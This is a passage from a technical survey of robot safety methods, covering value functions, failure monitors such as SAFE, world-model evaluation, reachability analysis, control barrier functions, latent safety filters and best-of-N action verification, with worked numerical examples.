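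The relevant hazards also change as robots improve. In the comparison of three training methods, the policy trained without demonstrations of the target tasks never broke the rules about reaching into cabinets and appliances. Once training included such demonstrations, the robot did break those rules, and its rate of failed transfers, such as spills, roughly doubled. A list of hazards based on the weaker policy's accidents would have omitted reaching into cabinets and appliances.

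Naming a hazard doesn't ensure a learned judge will detect it either. Tian and colleagues gave GVL written summaries of the common failures for each task, and its rankings barely improved. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Pouring and tool use needed examples of failures with a reward for each moment, which raised accuracy by about 10%. These examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the benefit on new tasks could be smaller.

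A list that covers most accidents may not cover most of the damage. Suppose 95% of accidents are on the list and cause \$5 of damage each on average, while the other 5% cause \$500 each. The unlisted accidents then account for 84% of the total damage.

None of these studies measured what share of real accidents a short list would catch. To estimate it, people who haven't seen the list could watch robot runs and write down everything that went wrong, and researchers could then count how many of those entries fit a category on the list. The short reasons that RoboArena's evaluators already write for some of their verdicts would be a place to start. Until this is measured, a clean result from such a list supports only the claim that the robot avoided the listed hazards, not that it harmed nothing.

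## Judging actions whose consequences come later

When a robot picks up a charger slightly crooked, a judge that calls the grasp bad is predicting that the charger will fail to go in several seconds later. In the *HexaShell* tests, every charger that tilted by three degrees or more failed to go in. A judge that accepts a cup the robot has balanced on a stack of plates is also making a prediction, that the stack will stay up. If the stack falls a minute after the recording ends, the judge was wrong about the task, even if it described the final frame correctly.

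### The value of an action

Reinforcement learning has a standard way of writing such forecasts. If the robot is in state $s$, takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$ until the attempt ends at time $T$, the value of the action is the total reward it can expect:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_T \,\big|\, s_t=s,\ a_t=a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\bigr].$$

If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the attempt will succeed. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward when the policy also chooses the first action.

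The superscript $\pi$ matters because the same grasp can be good for one policy and bad for another. Suppose a charger lies near the edge of a table. A quick grasp from above always picks it up but leaves it crooked. A slower grasp from the side holds it straight but knocks it off the table one time in five. Two policies each insert the charger 95% of the time when the grip is straight, so the slow grasp has a value of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 for either. When the grip is crooked, the first policy straightens the charger against the table and succeeds 90% of the time. The second tries to insert it without straightening it and succeeds 10% of the time.

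| Policy that carries on | Value of quick, crooked grasp | Value of slow, straight grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Can correct its grip | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Cannot correct its grip | 0.10 | 0.76 |

The first policy should grasp quickly and the second slowly. Nobody can judge which grasp is better without knowing what the robot will do next.

A learned value function therefore goes out of date as the policy improves. If developers train it on the second policy's attempts, it will give the crooked grasp a value of 0.10 even after the robot has learned to straighten the charger. If they train it on equal numbers of crooked grasps by each policy, it will predict 0.50, which is wrong for both policies.

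The value also covers only the rewards up to time $T$. If the attempt officially ends when the gripper opens, a stack that falls ten seconds later doesn't lower the value of the action that built it.

### How RECAP uses a value function

RECAP, a training method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, uses such forecasts to train robots on long tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as a cycle of four steps.

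1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. The researchers train a value function on all the attempts so far. Every time step costs one point, and a failure costs a large extra amount. In a successful attempt, the value at any moment is therefore minus the number of steps still to go.
3. A program uses the value function to work out whether each recorded action helped.
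4. The policy trains on good and bad actions alike, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input. When the robot later performs the task, the input says "positive".

The value function is a vision-language model that receives the robot's observations and the instruction, but no proposed action. It estimates $V$, not $Q$. To judge an action, the program compares the forecast before it with the forecast $N$ steps later:

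$$A = -N + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose the value function predicts that 400 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 300. The advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the forecast. If the robot fumbles and the second prediction is 420, the advantage is −70. An action counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task. Calculating the advantage requires a record of what followed the action, so the result can be used to improve the next version of the policy but not to stop the action being judged.

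Amin and colleagues retrain the value function after each round of practice, which limits how out of date it gets. Its training data still include both human demonstrations and attempts by older policies, so its forecasts reflect a mix of behaviours. They also label every human correction as positive without consulting the value function, because they assume that experts correct well.

Practice with RECAP more than doubled the successful completions per hour of a policy already trained on demonstrations, both for espresso and for a varied laundry task, and roughly halved its failure rate on both. In a narrower test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time.

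These figures measure the whole method, including the extra robot data and, on some tasks, the human corrections, so they don't show how accurate the value function's forecasts are. Amin and colleagues also used the same robot data and the value function's advantages to train a policy with an older method, which gives more weight to actions with a higher advantage. That policy completed far fewer T-shirts and shorts per hour than RECAP's, which suggests that performance depends heavily on how training uses the advantages.

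### Forecasting failure while the robot works

To prevent a failure, a monitor has to predict it during the attempt. The SAFE monitor, which uses a policy's internal features, does this in four stages (*SAFE*, 2025).

1. Each time the VLA computes an action chunk, the monitor copies the numbers in the model's last layer, just before the model turns them into actions.
2. A small network converts these features into a failure score. In one version, the network scores each moment separately and adds the scores up. In another, a recurrent network keeps a summary of the earlier features and returns a score between 0 and 1.
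3. A program compares the score with a threshold that changes over the course of the attempt.
4. If the score crosses the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the robot can stop, back up or ask a person for help.

The network learns from rollouts labelled only with their final success or failure. Training raises its score at every moment of a failed rollout, including moments before anything visibly went wrong, so the network can learn to give early warnings.

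The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a way to set an error margin from held-out cases. In a simple version, developers run the monitor on 99 successful rollouts and record the largest amount by which each rollout's score exceeds a fixed average curve. They sort the 99 amounts and take the 90th smallest as the margin. If a new successful rollout comes from the same source, its amount is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the margin. SAFE uses a margin that varies over time, but it similarly guarantees that a successful rollout stays below the threshold throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where the developers choose $\alpha$.

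This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A monitor that produced random scores would also satisfy it, and would raise an alarm in about 10% of failures. As with success detectors, most alarms can still be false if the policy rarely fails.

### How well and how early SAFE detects failures

*SAFE* reports a test of its method on a real robot arm, with 13 tasks and 60 attempts per task, half of them failures. The metric was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher peak score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 50%. The better version of the method reached 86.8% on the tasks it had trained on and 64.2% on three tasks held out from training. In simulation, the average fell less, from 81.4% to 78.0%.

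When a VLA called π0-FAST attempted simulated household tasks, SAFE predicted 40% of the failures after the first time step. The robot has hardly moved by then, so these early alarms probably reflect the scene, the instruction or the policy's first plan more than mistakes in its movements. They could help someone decide whether to let the robot start, but they don't identify an action to avoid.

For other failures, the lead time depends on when the failure began. Annotators watching the videos marked the moment they would have taken over. If the policy froze or kept missing a grasp, they waited a few seconds or a few tries before marking a failure, so a monitor that reacted to the first freeze would gain several seconds of apparent lead. Some attempts looked fine until time ran out, and the annotators marked those failures only at the end.

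Elapsed time could also have inflated the scores. In one simulator, successful attempts stop as soon as the task is done, while failures run to the time limit, so duration alone would separate them perfectly. *SAFE* removes this cue by cutting all attempts at a task to the same length before scoring them.

The conformal guarantee weakened on new tasks because the threshold came from familiar ones. On three of the five test sets, successful attempts at unfamiliar tasks triggered alarms more often than $\alpha$ allowed. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) retested the method with clutter, new objects, different lighting and other changes. With one policy on a real robot, SAFE's F1 score for detecting failures averaged 0.41 over a range of thresholds, while a program that always predicted failure scored 0.73. That program would be useless as a monitor because it would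 stop every successful attempt, and F1 doesn't reward a monitor for letting those continue. But 0.41 is still low when more than half of the attempts failed. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to the monitor's training and calibration data raised the score to 0.54.

### Sentinel and FAIL-Detect

Sentinel checks whether the policy's plans stay consistent from one step to the next. Consecutive action chunks overlap in time, so its consistency test, STAC, samples many possible chunks at each step and measures how much the old and new plans differ over the period they share. A policy that steadily carries out the wrong plan would pass this test, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot will finish in time, as Liang and colleagues explain.

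FAIL-Detect compared several ways of detecting failures in policies trained for a single task. The two that did best, LogpZO and RND, learn what successful attempts look like and give a high score to anything unfamiliar. They need no examples of failure, but a new task can look unfamiliar even when the robot is doing it well.

*SAFE* compares adapted versions of these methods on tasks held out from training. The numbers are areas under the ROC curve, in per cent.

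| Monitor | π0-FAST, simulated | π0, simulated | Reimplemented π0, simulated | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, summed scores | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 | 64.2 |
| SAFE, recurrent | 84.5 | 71.1 | 80.1 | 58.7 |
| STAC (from Sentinel) | 85.3 | 47.9 | 62.2 | not tested |
| LogpZO (from FAIL-Detect) | 83.1 | 73.2 | 74.7 | 52.2 |
| RND (from FAIL-Detect) | 81.6 | 69.4 | 65.9 | 45.8 |

SAFE has the most consistent results, but differences of a few points mean little because individual figures varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 21 points when the held-out tasks changed.

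The comparison also used modified versions of the rival systems. STAC used 10 sampled chunks per step instead of the original 256, and it ran without Sentinel's vision-language model. LogpZO and RND received the VLA's internal features and trained on failures as well as successes. SAFE has a clearer advantage in speed. Sampling 10 chunks made π0-FAST 2.2 times slower, whereas SAFE's small network added less than a millisecond.

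### Predicting the outcome and judging the prediction

A world model's prediction can show what will go wrong, which a failure score doesn't. The policy receives a starting picture and proposes a chunk of actions, and the world model generates the frames that would follow. The policy responds to those frames with another chunk, and this repeats until the attempt ends. A judge then scores the finished video. Developers can use this method to evaluate a policy without running the robot, or to compare candidate actions before choosing one.

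The final verdict can be wrong because the generated video is wrong or because the judge misreads it. To avoid the first error, the generated attempt must end in the same success or failure as the real one would have, which Wan and colleagues call "outcome preservation".

Small prediction errors can add up over a long attempt. If each step is right with probability 99%, the errors are independent, and none is ever corrected, the chance that all 100 steps are right is

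$$0.99^{100}\approx 36.6\%.$$

Real predictions can do better. Many errors, such as a misplaced shadow, don't affect the outcome. The policy can also respond to an error in the video as it would to a real slip. If it corrects nine errors in ten, the chance of finishing without an uncorrected error rises to $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. If errors cluster in a few difficult attempts, more of the other attempts will be free of them.

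A world model's accuracy can fall as its prediction gets longer, because it generates each new stretch of video from its own earlier frames. A blurred plug in one frame can become a misshapen plug in the next. If accuracy per step falls from 99% in the first 50 steps to 97% in the next 50, the chance that all 100 steps are free of errors is 13%.

Realistic-looking frames are therefore weak evidence of a correct outcome. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people compare generated videos of robot attempts, each made by joining 20 to 30 segments, with videos of real attempts. Their rating scale had a separate grade for a stable, realistic video with the wrong ending. They found that, for evaluating policies, it mattered more that a video followed the robot's actions faithfully over the whole attempt than that it looked realistic over a short stretch.

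### The same judge on generated and recorded video

*GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) measures both kinds of error. The system combines a world model, a network that predicts the robot's joint positions, and a judge that decides at each frame whether the task is done. The judge is based on Robometer but omits its progress estimate, because real recordings contain detours and retries that make progress labels unreliable.

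The developers tested the system on six two-armed tasks, with 20 real attempts per task. The judge was right about 87% of the recorded videos and 79% of the generated ones, a drop they attribute to flaws in the generated video. Accuracy fell from 95% to 80% for pulling out a plug and rose from 60% to 65% for folding towels, but each recorded attempt shifts a task's score by five percentage points. A general-purpose model with 122 billion parameters did about equally badly on both kinds of video, at 58% and 60%.

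In a separate test, *GE-Sim 2.0* compares a policy's outcomes inside the world model with those on the real robot. The overall success rates differed by no more than one percentage point, but only 81% of individual attempts ended the same way. The rates stayed close because attempts that succeeded only in the world model were largely offset by attempts that succeeded only on the real robot. The system could therefore estimate this policy's success rate much better than it could predict the outcome of a particular attempt. Without the predicted joint positions, agreement on individual attempts fell to 74%.

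Picture quality also declined over time. When the developers replayed recorded actions for 50 seconds, the squared error in the main camera's generated pixels was about 2.4 times as large in the last ten seconds as in the first ten. Most of this increase came early in the replay.

The judge was still good enough to help select training data. The developers generated attempts, kept those the judge scored highly and added them to the policy's demonstrations. The average success rate on three real tasks rose from 42% to 57%. This comparison doesn't show how much the judge contributed, because the policy also received more data.

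Other systems use different judges. In VeoEval, described by Wan and colleagues, a person scores each generated attempt. This avoids the errors of an automatic judge, but the attempt may still show a success that would not have happened in reality. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) introduced WorldGym, which uses a vision-language model as the judge. WorldGym ranked several policies correctly, although realistic contact with objects remained difficult to generate. *WorldEval* (2025) feeds the policy's internal representation of its actions into the video generator and also uses a ready-made model to judge success.

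A correct ranking doesn't show how often such a judge misreads generated videos. If it wrongly accepts a quarter of all failures, policies that succeed 40% and 60% of the time will appear to succeed 55% and 70% of the time, and their ranking won't change. The drop in *GE-Sim 2.0* is a reason to measure a judge's errors on generated video separately, since its accuracy on recordings may overstate its accuracy on generated video.

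### What waiting gains and loses

Waiting makes judging easier because the judge has less to predict. When a robot plugs in a charger, a judge assessing the grasp has to predict how the approach, alignment and push will go. Once the charger is in the socket, the judge only has to check the result. But if the robot cracked the socket while pushing, that check comes too late to prevent the damage.

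Suppose that 10 out of 100 attempts would crack the socket. An inspection at the end finds all ten cracks, but too late to prevent them. A monitor that runs during the approach might catch six of the ten and wrongly stop nine of the 90 harmless attempts. It would judge 87 attempts correctly, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would judge 90 correctly. But the first monitor would prevent six cracks by stopping 15 attempts, so it is worth having if a crack does more harm than two and a half stops.

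An alarm also has to arrive while the robot can still respond. The policy that Xu and colleagues used moves the robot for about 0.4 seconds before taking new images. A monitor that gets new features only when the policy does could miss a pin that bends 0.2 seconds after touching the socket. If the action can't be undone, a safety filter has to check it before the robot moves.

A verdict that comes too late for one attempt still helps with later ones. RECAP's value function and SAFE's failure score both learn from labels that people gave once the outcome was known, so the quality of their early forecasts depends on how long people waited before labelling. Suppose one stack in ten eventually falls, and half of those falls happen in the first minute. If people label stacks as soon as the gripper opens, 10% of the "success" labels will be wrong. If they wait a minute, about 5% will be.

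## Checking irreversible actions before the robot moves

An action is irreversible if no action available afterwards can restore what mattered. Spilling a liquid, cutting or breaking an object, and striking a person usually qualify. Whether an action is irreversible depends partly on what mattered, since sweeping up a broken vase restores the floor but not the vase.

An action often becomes irreversible before any damage is visible. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot that yanks an open bag of sweets upwards by its closed end. Once the bag is moving fast enough, the sweets will fall out even if the robot slows down or turns the bag. A monitor that waits for the first sweet to appear will raise its alarm too late to prevent the spill.

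Programmers can easily check code by trial and error because a failed run usually has no lasting effects. They can run a faulty function in an isolated environment, delete the results and try again repeatedly. A robot can't undo a cut, yet making the cut is the only conclusive test of whether its knife will slip. Any earlier check has to rely on a model of what the cut would do, and the available methods differ in how much they can guarantee.

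### The safety value of a state

Reachability analysis gives the strongest guarantee. It starts from a margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive if state $s$ is acceptable and negative if a failure has happened. For a robot near a wall, the margin could be the distance to the wall. If $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, the safety value is

$$V(s)=\min\Bigl\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

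The value of a state is the smaller of the current margin and the best value the robot can reach with its next action. Applying this rule repeatedly gives the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot does everything it can to stay safe. A negative value means failure is unavoidable. If the value is positive, at least one action keeps it positive.

Suppose a mobile robot drives towards a wall at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 3 m/s². To stop, it needs

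$$1.5\times 0.2+\frac{1.5^2}{2\times 3}=0.3+0.375=0.675\ \text{m}.$$

When the robot is 0.6 metres from the wall, the margin is still positive and nothing has gone wrong, but if the robot can only brake, its safety value is already negative.

Because the safety value takes a minimum instead of adding up rewards as the value functions in the previous section do, many good moments can't make up for a bad one. It also assumes the robot will take the safest possible actions from now on rather than follow a particular policy, so it stays correct when developers retrain the policy. The robot can use it as a filter by following its policy as long as the next state has a positive value, and otherwise taking the safest action.

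Computing the value exactly usually means storing it at every point on a grid of states. Serlin and colleagues (2023) note in *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* that this is impractical above about five dimensions. With 50 grid points per dimension, a five-dimensional grid needs about 310 million values. A seven-joint arm needs 14 dimensions for its joint positions and speeds, which means about $6\times10^{23}$ values, before counting any objects.

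### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the search through possible futures with a condition on the present moment. It is a function $h(s)$ that is negative in every unsafe state. Wherever $h(s)\ge 0$, the robot must have an action within its motors' limits that satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -\alpha\bigl(h(s)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. (So and colleagues use the opposite sign for $h$.) If $\alpha(h)=2h$, a margin of 0.2 may shrink by at most 0.4 per second, a margin of 0.05 by at most 0.1, and a margin of zero not at all. A robot that starts with $h\ge0$ and always satisfies the condition therefore stays safe. Among the actions that satisfy it, the filter chooses the one closest to the policy's proposal, so the robot slows down gradually and doesn't need an emergency stop at the last moment.

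The difficulty is finding an $h$ for which a suitable action always exists. An example from So and colleagues is a vehicle that has limited acceleration and must not cross a line. One natural $h$ lets the vehicle approach at up to 1 m/s for every metre it is from the line. At 10 metres this permits 10 m/s, but with a braking limit of 1 m/s² the vehicle would need 50 metres to stop.

To avoid this difficulty, So and colleagues start from an existing policy. They prove that, for any policy, the worst margin that will occur under it is a valid barrier function. A crude policy such as "brake hard" is enough, and developers only have to evaluate it, which is easier than finding the best response to every danger. The resulting filter is more cautious than one based on the best responses, because it also keeps the robot out of states where swerving would work but braking wouldn't.

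They then trained a neural network to approximate this function and tested it on a simulated F-16 jet with a 16-dimensional state and on two real drones. The proof covers only the exact function. If the network overestimates the margin by 5 centimetres, the robot in the example could get within 0.625 metres of the wall before braking, and crash. So and colleagues stress that they can't claim any safety guarantee without verifying that the network satisfies the condition. Wan and colleagues point out that their experiments don't include this verification. They add that errors in the model of the robot's dynamics can also make the filter unsafe.

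### Keeping a verified stop in reserve

In fail-safe planning, the robot executes a motion only if it has already verified that it can stop safely afterwards, so it doesn't need a value for every state. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) applies the idea to vehicles and justifies it by induction. The vehicle starts with a verified stop. While it moves, the planner looks for a next motion that also leaves a verified stop available. If the planner finds none, the vehicle carries out the stop it already has.

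Reachability-based trajectory design (RTD) makes this check fast enough to repeat while the robot drives. *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design* (Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure for ground robots among stationary obstacles.

1. Engineers define a family of trajectories with a few adjustable numbers, such as speed and turning rate. Every plan includes a braking manoeuvre.
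2. Before the robot runs, a program computes a region that contains everywhere the robot could go while following any of these trajectories, including its errors in following them.
3. While the robot moves, its sensors locate obstacles, and the program rules out every trajectory whose region touches one.
4. An optimiser picks the best remaining trajectory. If it doesn't find one in time, the robot brakes along the path that the program verified in the previous round.

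Kousik and colleagues tested RTD on a Segway base moving at up to 1.25 m/s, with a new plan every half second, and on a small car-like robot at 1.5 m/s. They report that RTD stayed safe in thousands of simulations and dozens of real runs.

People and vehicles move while the robot brakes, so a verified stop has to allow for where they could go. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a verifier for automated driving that checks the fail-safe trajectory against every position other road users could occupy under worst-case assumptions. The robot in the braking example takes 0.7 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.12 metres in that time. The robot therefore needs a gap of about 1.8 metres instead of 0.675 metres.

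Wan and colleagues describe a similar layer for a robot arm that Thumm and Althoff trained next to a simulated person. The layer lets the arm move only if it can stop completely before the person could come within its range. It also improved the trained policy, because serious collisions no longer cut practice episodes short.

### Learning the value from images

These methods need equations for how the world moves and a formula that defines failure, and nobody has usable versions of either for sweets sliding around in a soft bag. Nakamura and colleagues therefore compute the safety value inside a learned world model and call the result a latent safety filter.

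The world model compresses camera images into a latent state, a long list of numbers, and predicts how actions will change it. People label which recorded images show a failure, and a classifier trained on those labels supplies the margin $\ell$. Reinforcement learning then approximates the safety value and the safest action using only the model's predictions, without further spills. But the 1,300 recordings used to train the world model for the bag included 150 deliberate spills.

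Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. They used 250 starting states in which a collision was avoidable. The safest actions of the image-based filter avoided a collision in 240 of them, compared with 246 for a version that received the car's true position.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others. It was allowed to touch and tilt the other two but not topple them. In one bad run, the safety value flagged a problem at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the failure classifier flagged it only at step 28, after they had fallen. With the filter, the share of runs in which a block fell dropped from 36% to 20%, and successful lifts rose from 64% to 80%.

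For the real bag, the researchers trained a policy on demonstrations of the dangerous grasp, with the bag sealed inside so that nothing fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet fell out. The filter didn't change the performance of a careful policy, so it wasn't preventing spills just by blocking movement.

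The filter worked for bags of a different colour but not for two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. In one of these runs it began to intervene before the spill but didn't prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues say their method has no formal assurance, since the world model, the failure classifier and the learned value can all be wrong. They also note that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so its training needs some unsafe data. Recording 150 spills of sweets is easy enough, but nobody can collect that many recordings of a robot striking people.

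Later work makes such filters more flexible. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses the learned value as a barrier function, and *AnySafe* (2025) lets users change what counts as a failure while the robot is running.

### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

A latent filter can't respond to a danger its sensors don't detect. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. A filter that used both an ordinary and an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With only the ordinary camera, the filter left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials, because it had not learned that lifting was the right response.

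The infrared camera was needed mainly for training. When the researchers trained a world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones, the robot using its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera on board. The filter still couldn't determine how hot the wax was, so the robot tended to lift the pan earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures.

In the second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera shows a spill once it happens, but not whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action chunks that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once.

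Kim and colleagues then adjusted each filter's threshold by conformal prediction. They calibrated on spills to limit missed dangers, with a target miss rate of 12%, whereas the SAFE monitor described earlier calibrates on successful attempts to limit false alarms. Afterwards, each filter let 7 of 50 full bottles spill. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed the motion in 60% of trials and the camera-only filter in 18%. Calibration thus made the camera-only filter about as safe as the one with touch, but it did so by blocking most harmless pours.

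*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) quantifies this drawback in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball past a block that appears only in the camera image. The paper compares three filters, each using a different latent state and calibrated to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| Latent state | Safe actions refused | Block collisions accepted | Goals reached |
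|---|---|---|---|
| From the planner's world model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Same, trained with safety labels too | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| From a separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but 48% of all runs ended in contact with a wall or the block. The separate encoder cut that share to about 7%, though it allowed more wall contacts than the other two filters. In these runs, the separate encoder used a different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions in the offline test.

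The third column shows that such guarantees can hold on average but fail for one kind of hazard. All three filters met the 2% target, to within sampling error, for unsafe actions as a whole. But the first filter had almost no information about the block and accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of it. Its overall rate stayed low because most unsafe actions involved walls, which it could avoid by using the ball's position. Mootz and colleagues also calibrated on random actions, so the guarantee doesn't yet cover the actions that a planner proposes.

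### Checking a plan and asking a person

The precondition check from classical planning, described earlier, can catch irreversible mistakes that are already in the plan, such as pouring into a cup that isn't upright. Text2Motion, as Wan and colleagues describe it, applies such a test to plans that a language model proposes, scoring a sequence of skills by whether the robot's policies for those skills can carry it out. People have to maintain the list of symbols by hand, and a plan to pour into a cracked cup passes if the list has no symbol for a cracked cup.

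A feasibility score alone doesn't protect against irreversible steps. Suppose a robot has to cut open a packet of fish, which works 90% of the time, and fetch a pan from behind a stack of pots, which works 30% of the time. If the two are independent, the plan succeeds 27% of the time in either order. But if the robot opens the fish first, it ends up with an open packet and no pan in 63% of attempts. Fetching the pan first avoids this, so a check should also cover what each step would leave behind if a later one failed.

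A plan can also be feasible but not what the person meant. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that uses conformal prediction to narrow down a language model's suggested actions. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person.

Suppose developers calibrate the method on instructions with known correct actions and allow it to rule out the correct action at most 10% of the time. This gives them a probability threshold of 0.15. If the robot is then told to pour away the old milk, it might give one carton a probability of 0.50, another 0.40 and a third 0.10. The first two cartons pass the threshold, so the robot asks before pouring.

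The 10% limit applies to all instructions together, including those for which the robot asks. If it asks half the time and all the mistakes fall in the other half, up to 20% of the actions it takes without asking could be wrong, which is a lot for irreversible actions. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take at least 999 calibration examples, and the robot would ask more often. The method also addresses only which action to take, so a robot that has chosen the right carton can still spill the milk.

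### Is a safe stop easier to check than a task?

When a robot can stop without causing harm, checking a motion is much easier than planning one. The braking check needs only a speed, a delay, a braking rate and a distance. It doesn't depend on where the robot is going or why, so the same check works across tasks. The planner has to find a motion that does the job, while the verifier only has to confirm that the robot can still stop in time. If the verifier can't confirm this, the robot stops and loses some time.

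Nakamura and colleagues' filter shows that some of this advantage carries over to handling objects. It corrected both a careless policy and a person operating the robot by remote control, with no information about the goal of either.

Even a formal proof holds only for the dynamics in the model. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 3, so it needs 0.86 metres to stop. If the check cleared it to continue at 0.7 metres from the wall, it will hit the wall at about 0.8 m/s. Kousik and colleagues' proof also depends on assumptions about the dynamics. They fitted the Segway's tracking errors to simulated data and checked the small car's braking by experiment. If either is wrong on a new surface, the proof no longer applies. Engineers can assume weaker brakes, but then the check rejects more safe motions.

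The proof also covers only the hazards somebody listed. Suppose the robot is carrying a 20-centimetre-wide bowl of soup. When the robot brakes at 3 m/s², the soup rises by about 3 centimetres at the front edge, even without sloshing, and may spill even though the robot never hits the wall. Braking at 1.5 m/s² halves the rise but lengthens the stopping distance to 1.05 metres.

Sometimes a robot can't stop safely by freezing. If it freezes while pouring, the liquid keeps flowing, so it has to tip the bottle back. If it is heating wax, it has to take the pan off the hotplate. A humanoid that locks its joints in the middle of a stride falls over. The simplest model of walking treats the body as an upside-down pendulum. In that model, a humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres up and moving at 1 m/s has to put a foot down about 30 centimetres ahead of that centre to come to rest. The verifier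 then has to predict whether the robot can take that step on this floor, past any obstacles, which is much closer in difficulty to walking itself.

Designers can sometimes make the check easy again by changing the task. A robot can pour over a sink, where a spill does no harm. A humanoid can keep its weight above its supporting foot throughout each step. This lets it pause at any moment, but it has to walk very slowly.

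## Using a verifier to choose among candidate actions

A safety filter only has to decide whether a proposed motion may go ahead, but a verifier can also compare several proposed motions and pick the one most likely to succeed. This method, called best-of-N selection, is the most direct practical test of the generator–verifier gap because it leaves the policy unchanged. If the robot succeeds more often, the verifier must have recognised good actions that the policy could produce but didn't reliably choose.

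### The loop and its delay

Many current VLAs generate actions from random noise, so running the same policy twice on the same images gives two different action chunks. Best-of-N selection uses this variation in a loop.

1. The robot takes camera images and reads the positions of its joints.
2. The policy generates N candidate chunks, each from different noise.
3. The verifier scores every candidate.
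4. The robot executes the first part of the highest-scoring chunk, often eight actions, and discards the rest.
5. The robot takes new images and the loop starts again.

Generating the candidates takes longer than verifying them. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, timed both steps using π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. Generating one candidate took 56 milliseconds, eight took 243 and 32 took 865. Their verifier, CoVer, added only about 8 milliseconds each time because it processes the images while the policy is still running. CoVer normally chooses among 40 candidates, which would take about 1.1 seconds if the trend continues. A robot that carries out 15 actions per second finishes eight in 0.53 seconds, so it would have to pause or act on old images.

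Large general-purpose models are far too slow to choose among a robot's candidate actions. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5 choose between two candidates in simulation. The median decision took 7.4 seconds with GPT-6 Astra and 27.7 seconds with GPT-5, compared with 0.68 seconds without a verifier. An attempt with 65 decisions would take eight minutes with GPT-6 Astra. Neither model had a higher success rate than the paper's own verifier, which has fewer than a million parameters and added 0.04 seconds.

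### How each verifier scores an action

Several verifiers measure candidates against human demonstrations. RoboMonkey fits a normal distribution to a few of the policy's actions and draws its candidates from it. Its verifier is a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model trained on synthetic preferences. A program creates these preferences from demonstrations by ranking actions higher when they are closer to the demonstrator's, so nobody has to rate the actions.

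CoVer checks whether an action fits the instruction. One network turns the images and the instruction into a list of numbers, a second does the same for the recent and proposed actions, and the score is the dot product of the two lists. During training, the verifier receives $B$ demonstrated situations along with their actions and has to match them up. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of situation $i$ paired with action $j$, the loss for situation $i$ is

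$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{s_{ij}}},$$

and a second term does the same with situations and actions swapped. The other actions in the batch serve as wrong answers, so CoVer needs no recorded failures. But most of these wrong answers come from other scenes or tasks, whereas the candidates on a robot are all attempts at the same task. Even on the easier problem of telling the demonstrated action from a random one, CoVer had a precision of 76.5% and a recall of 78.0%. If the test contained equal numbers of each, it accepted about 24% of the random actions.

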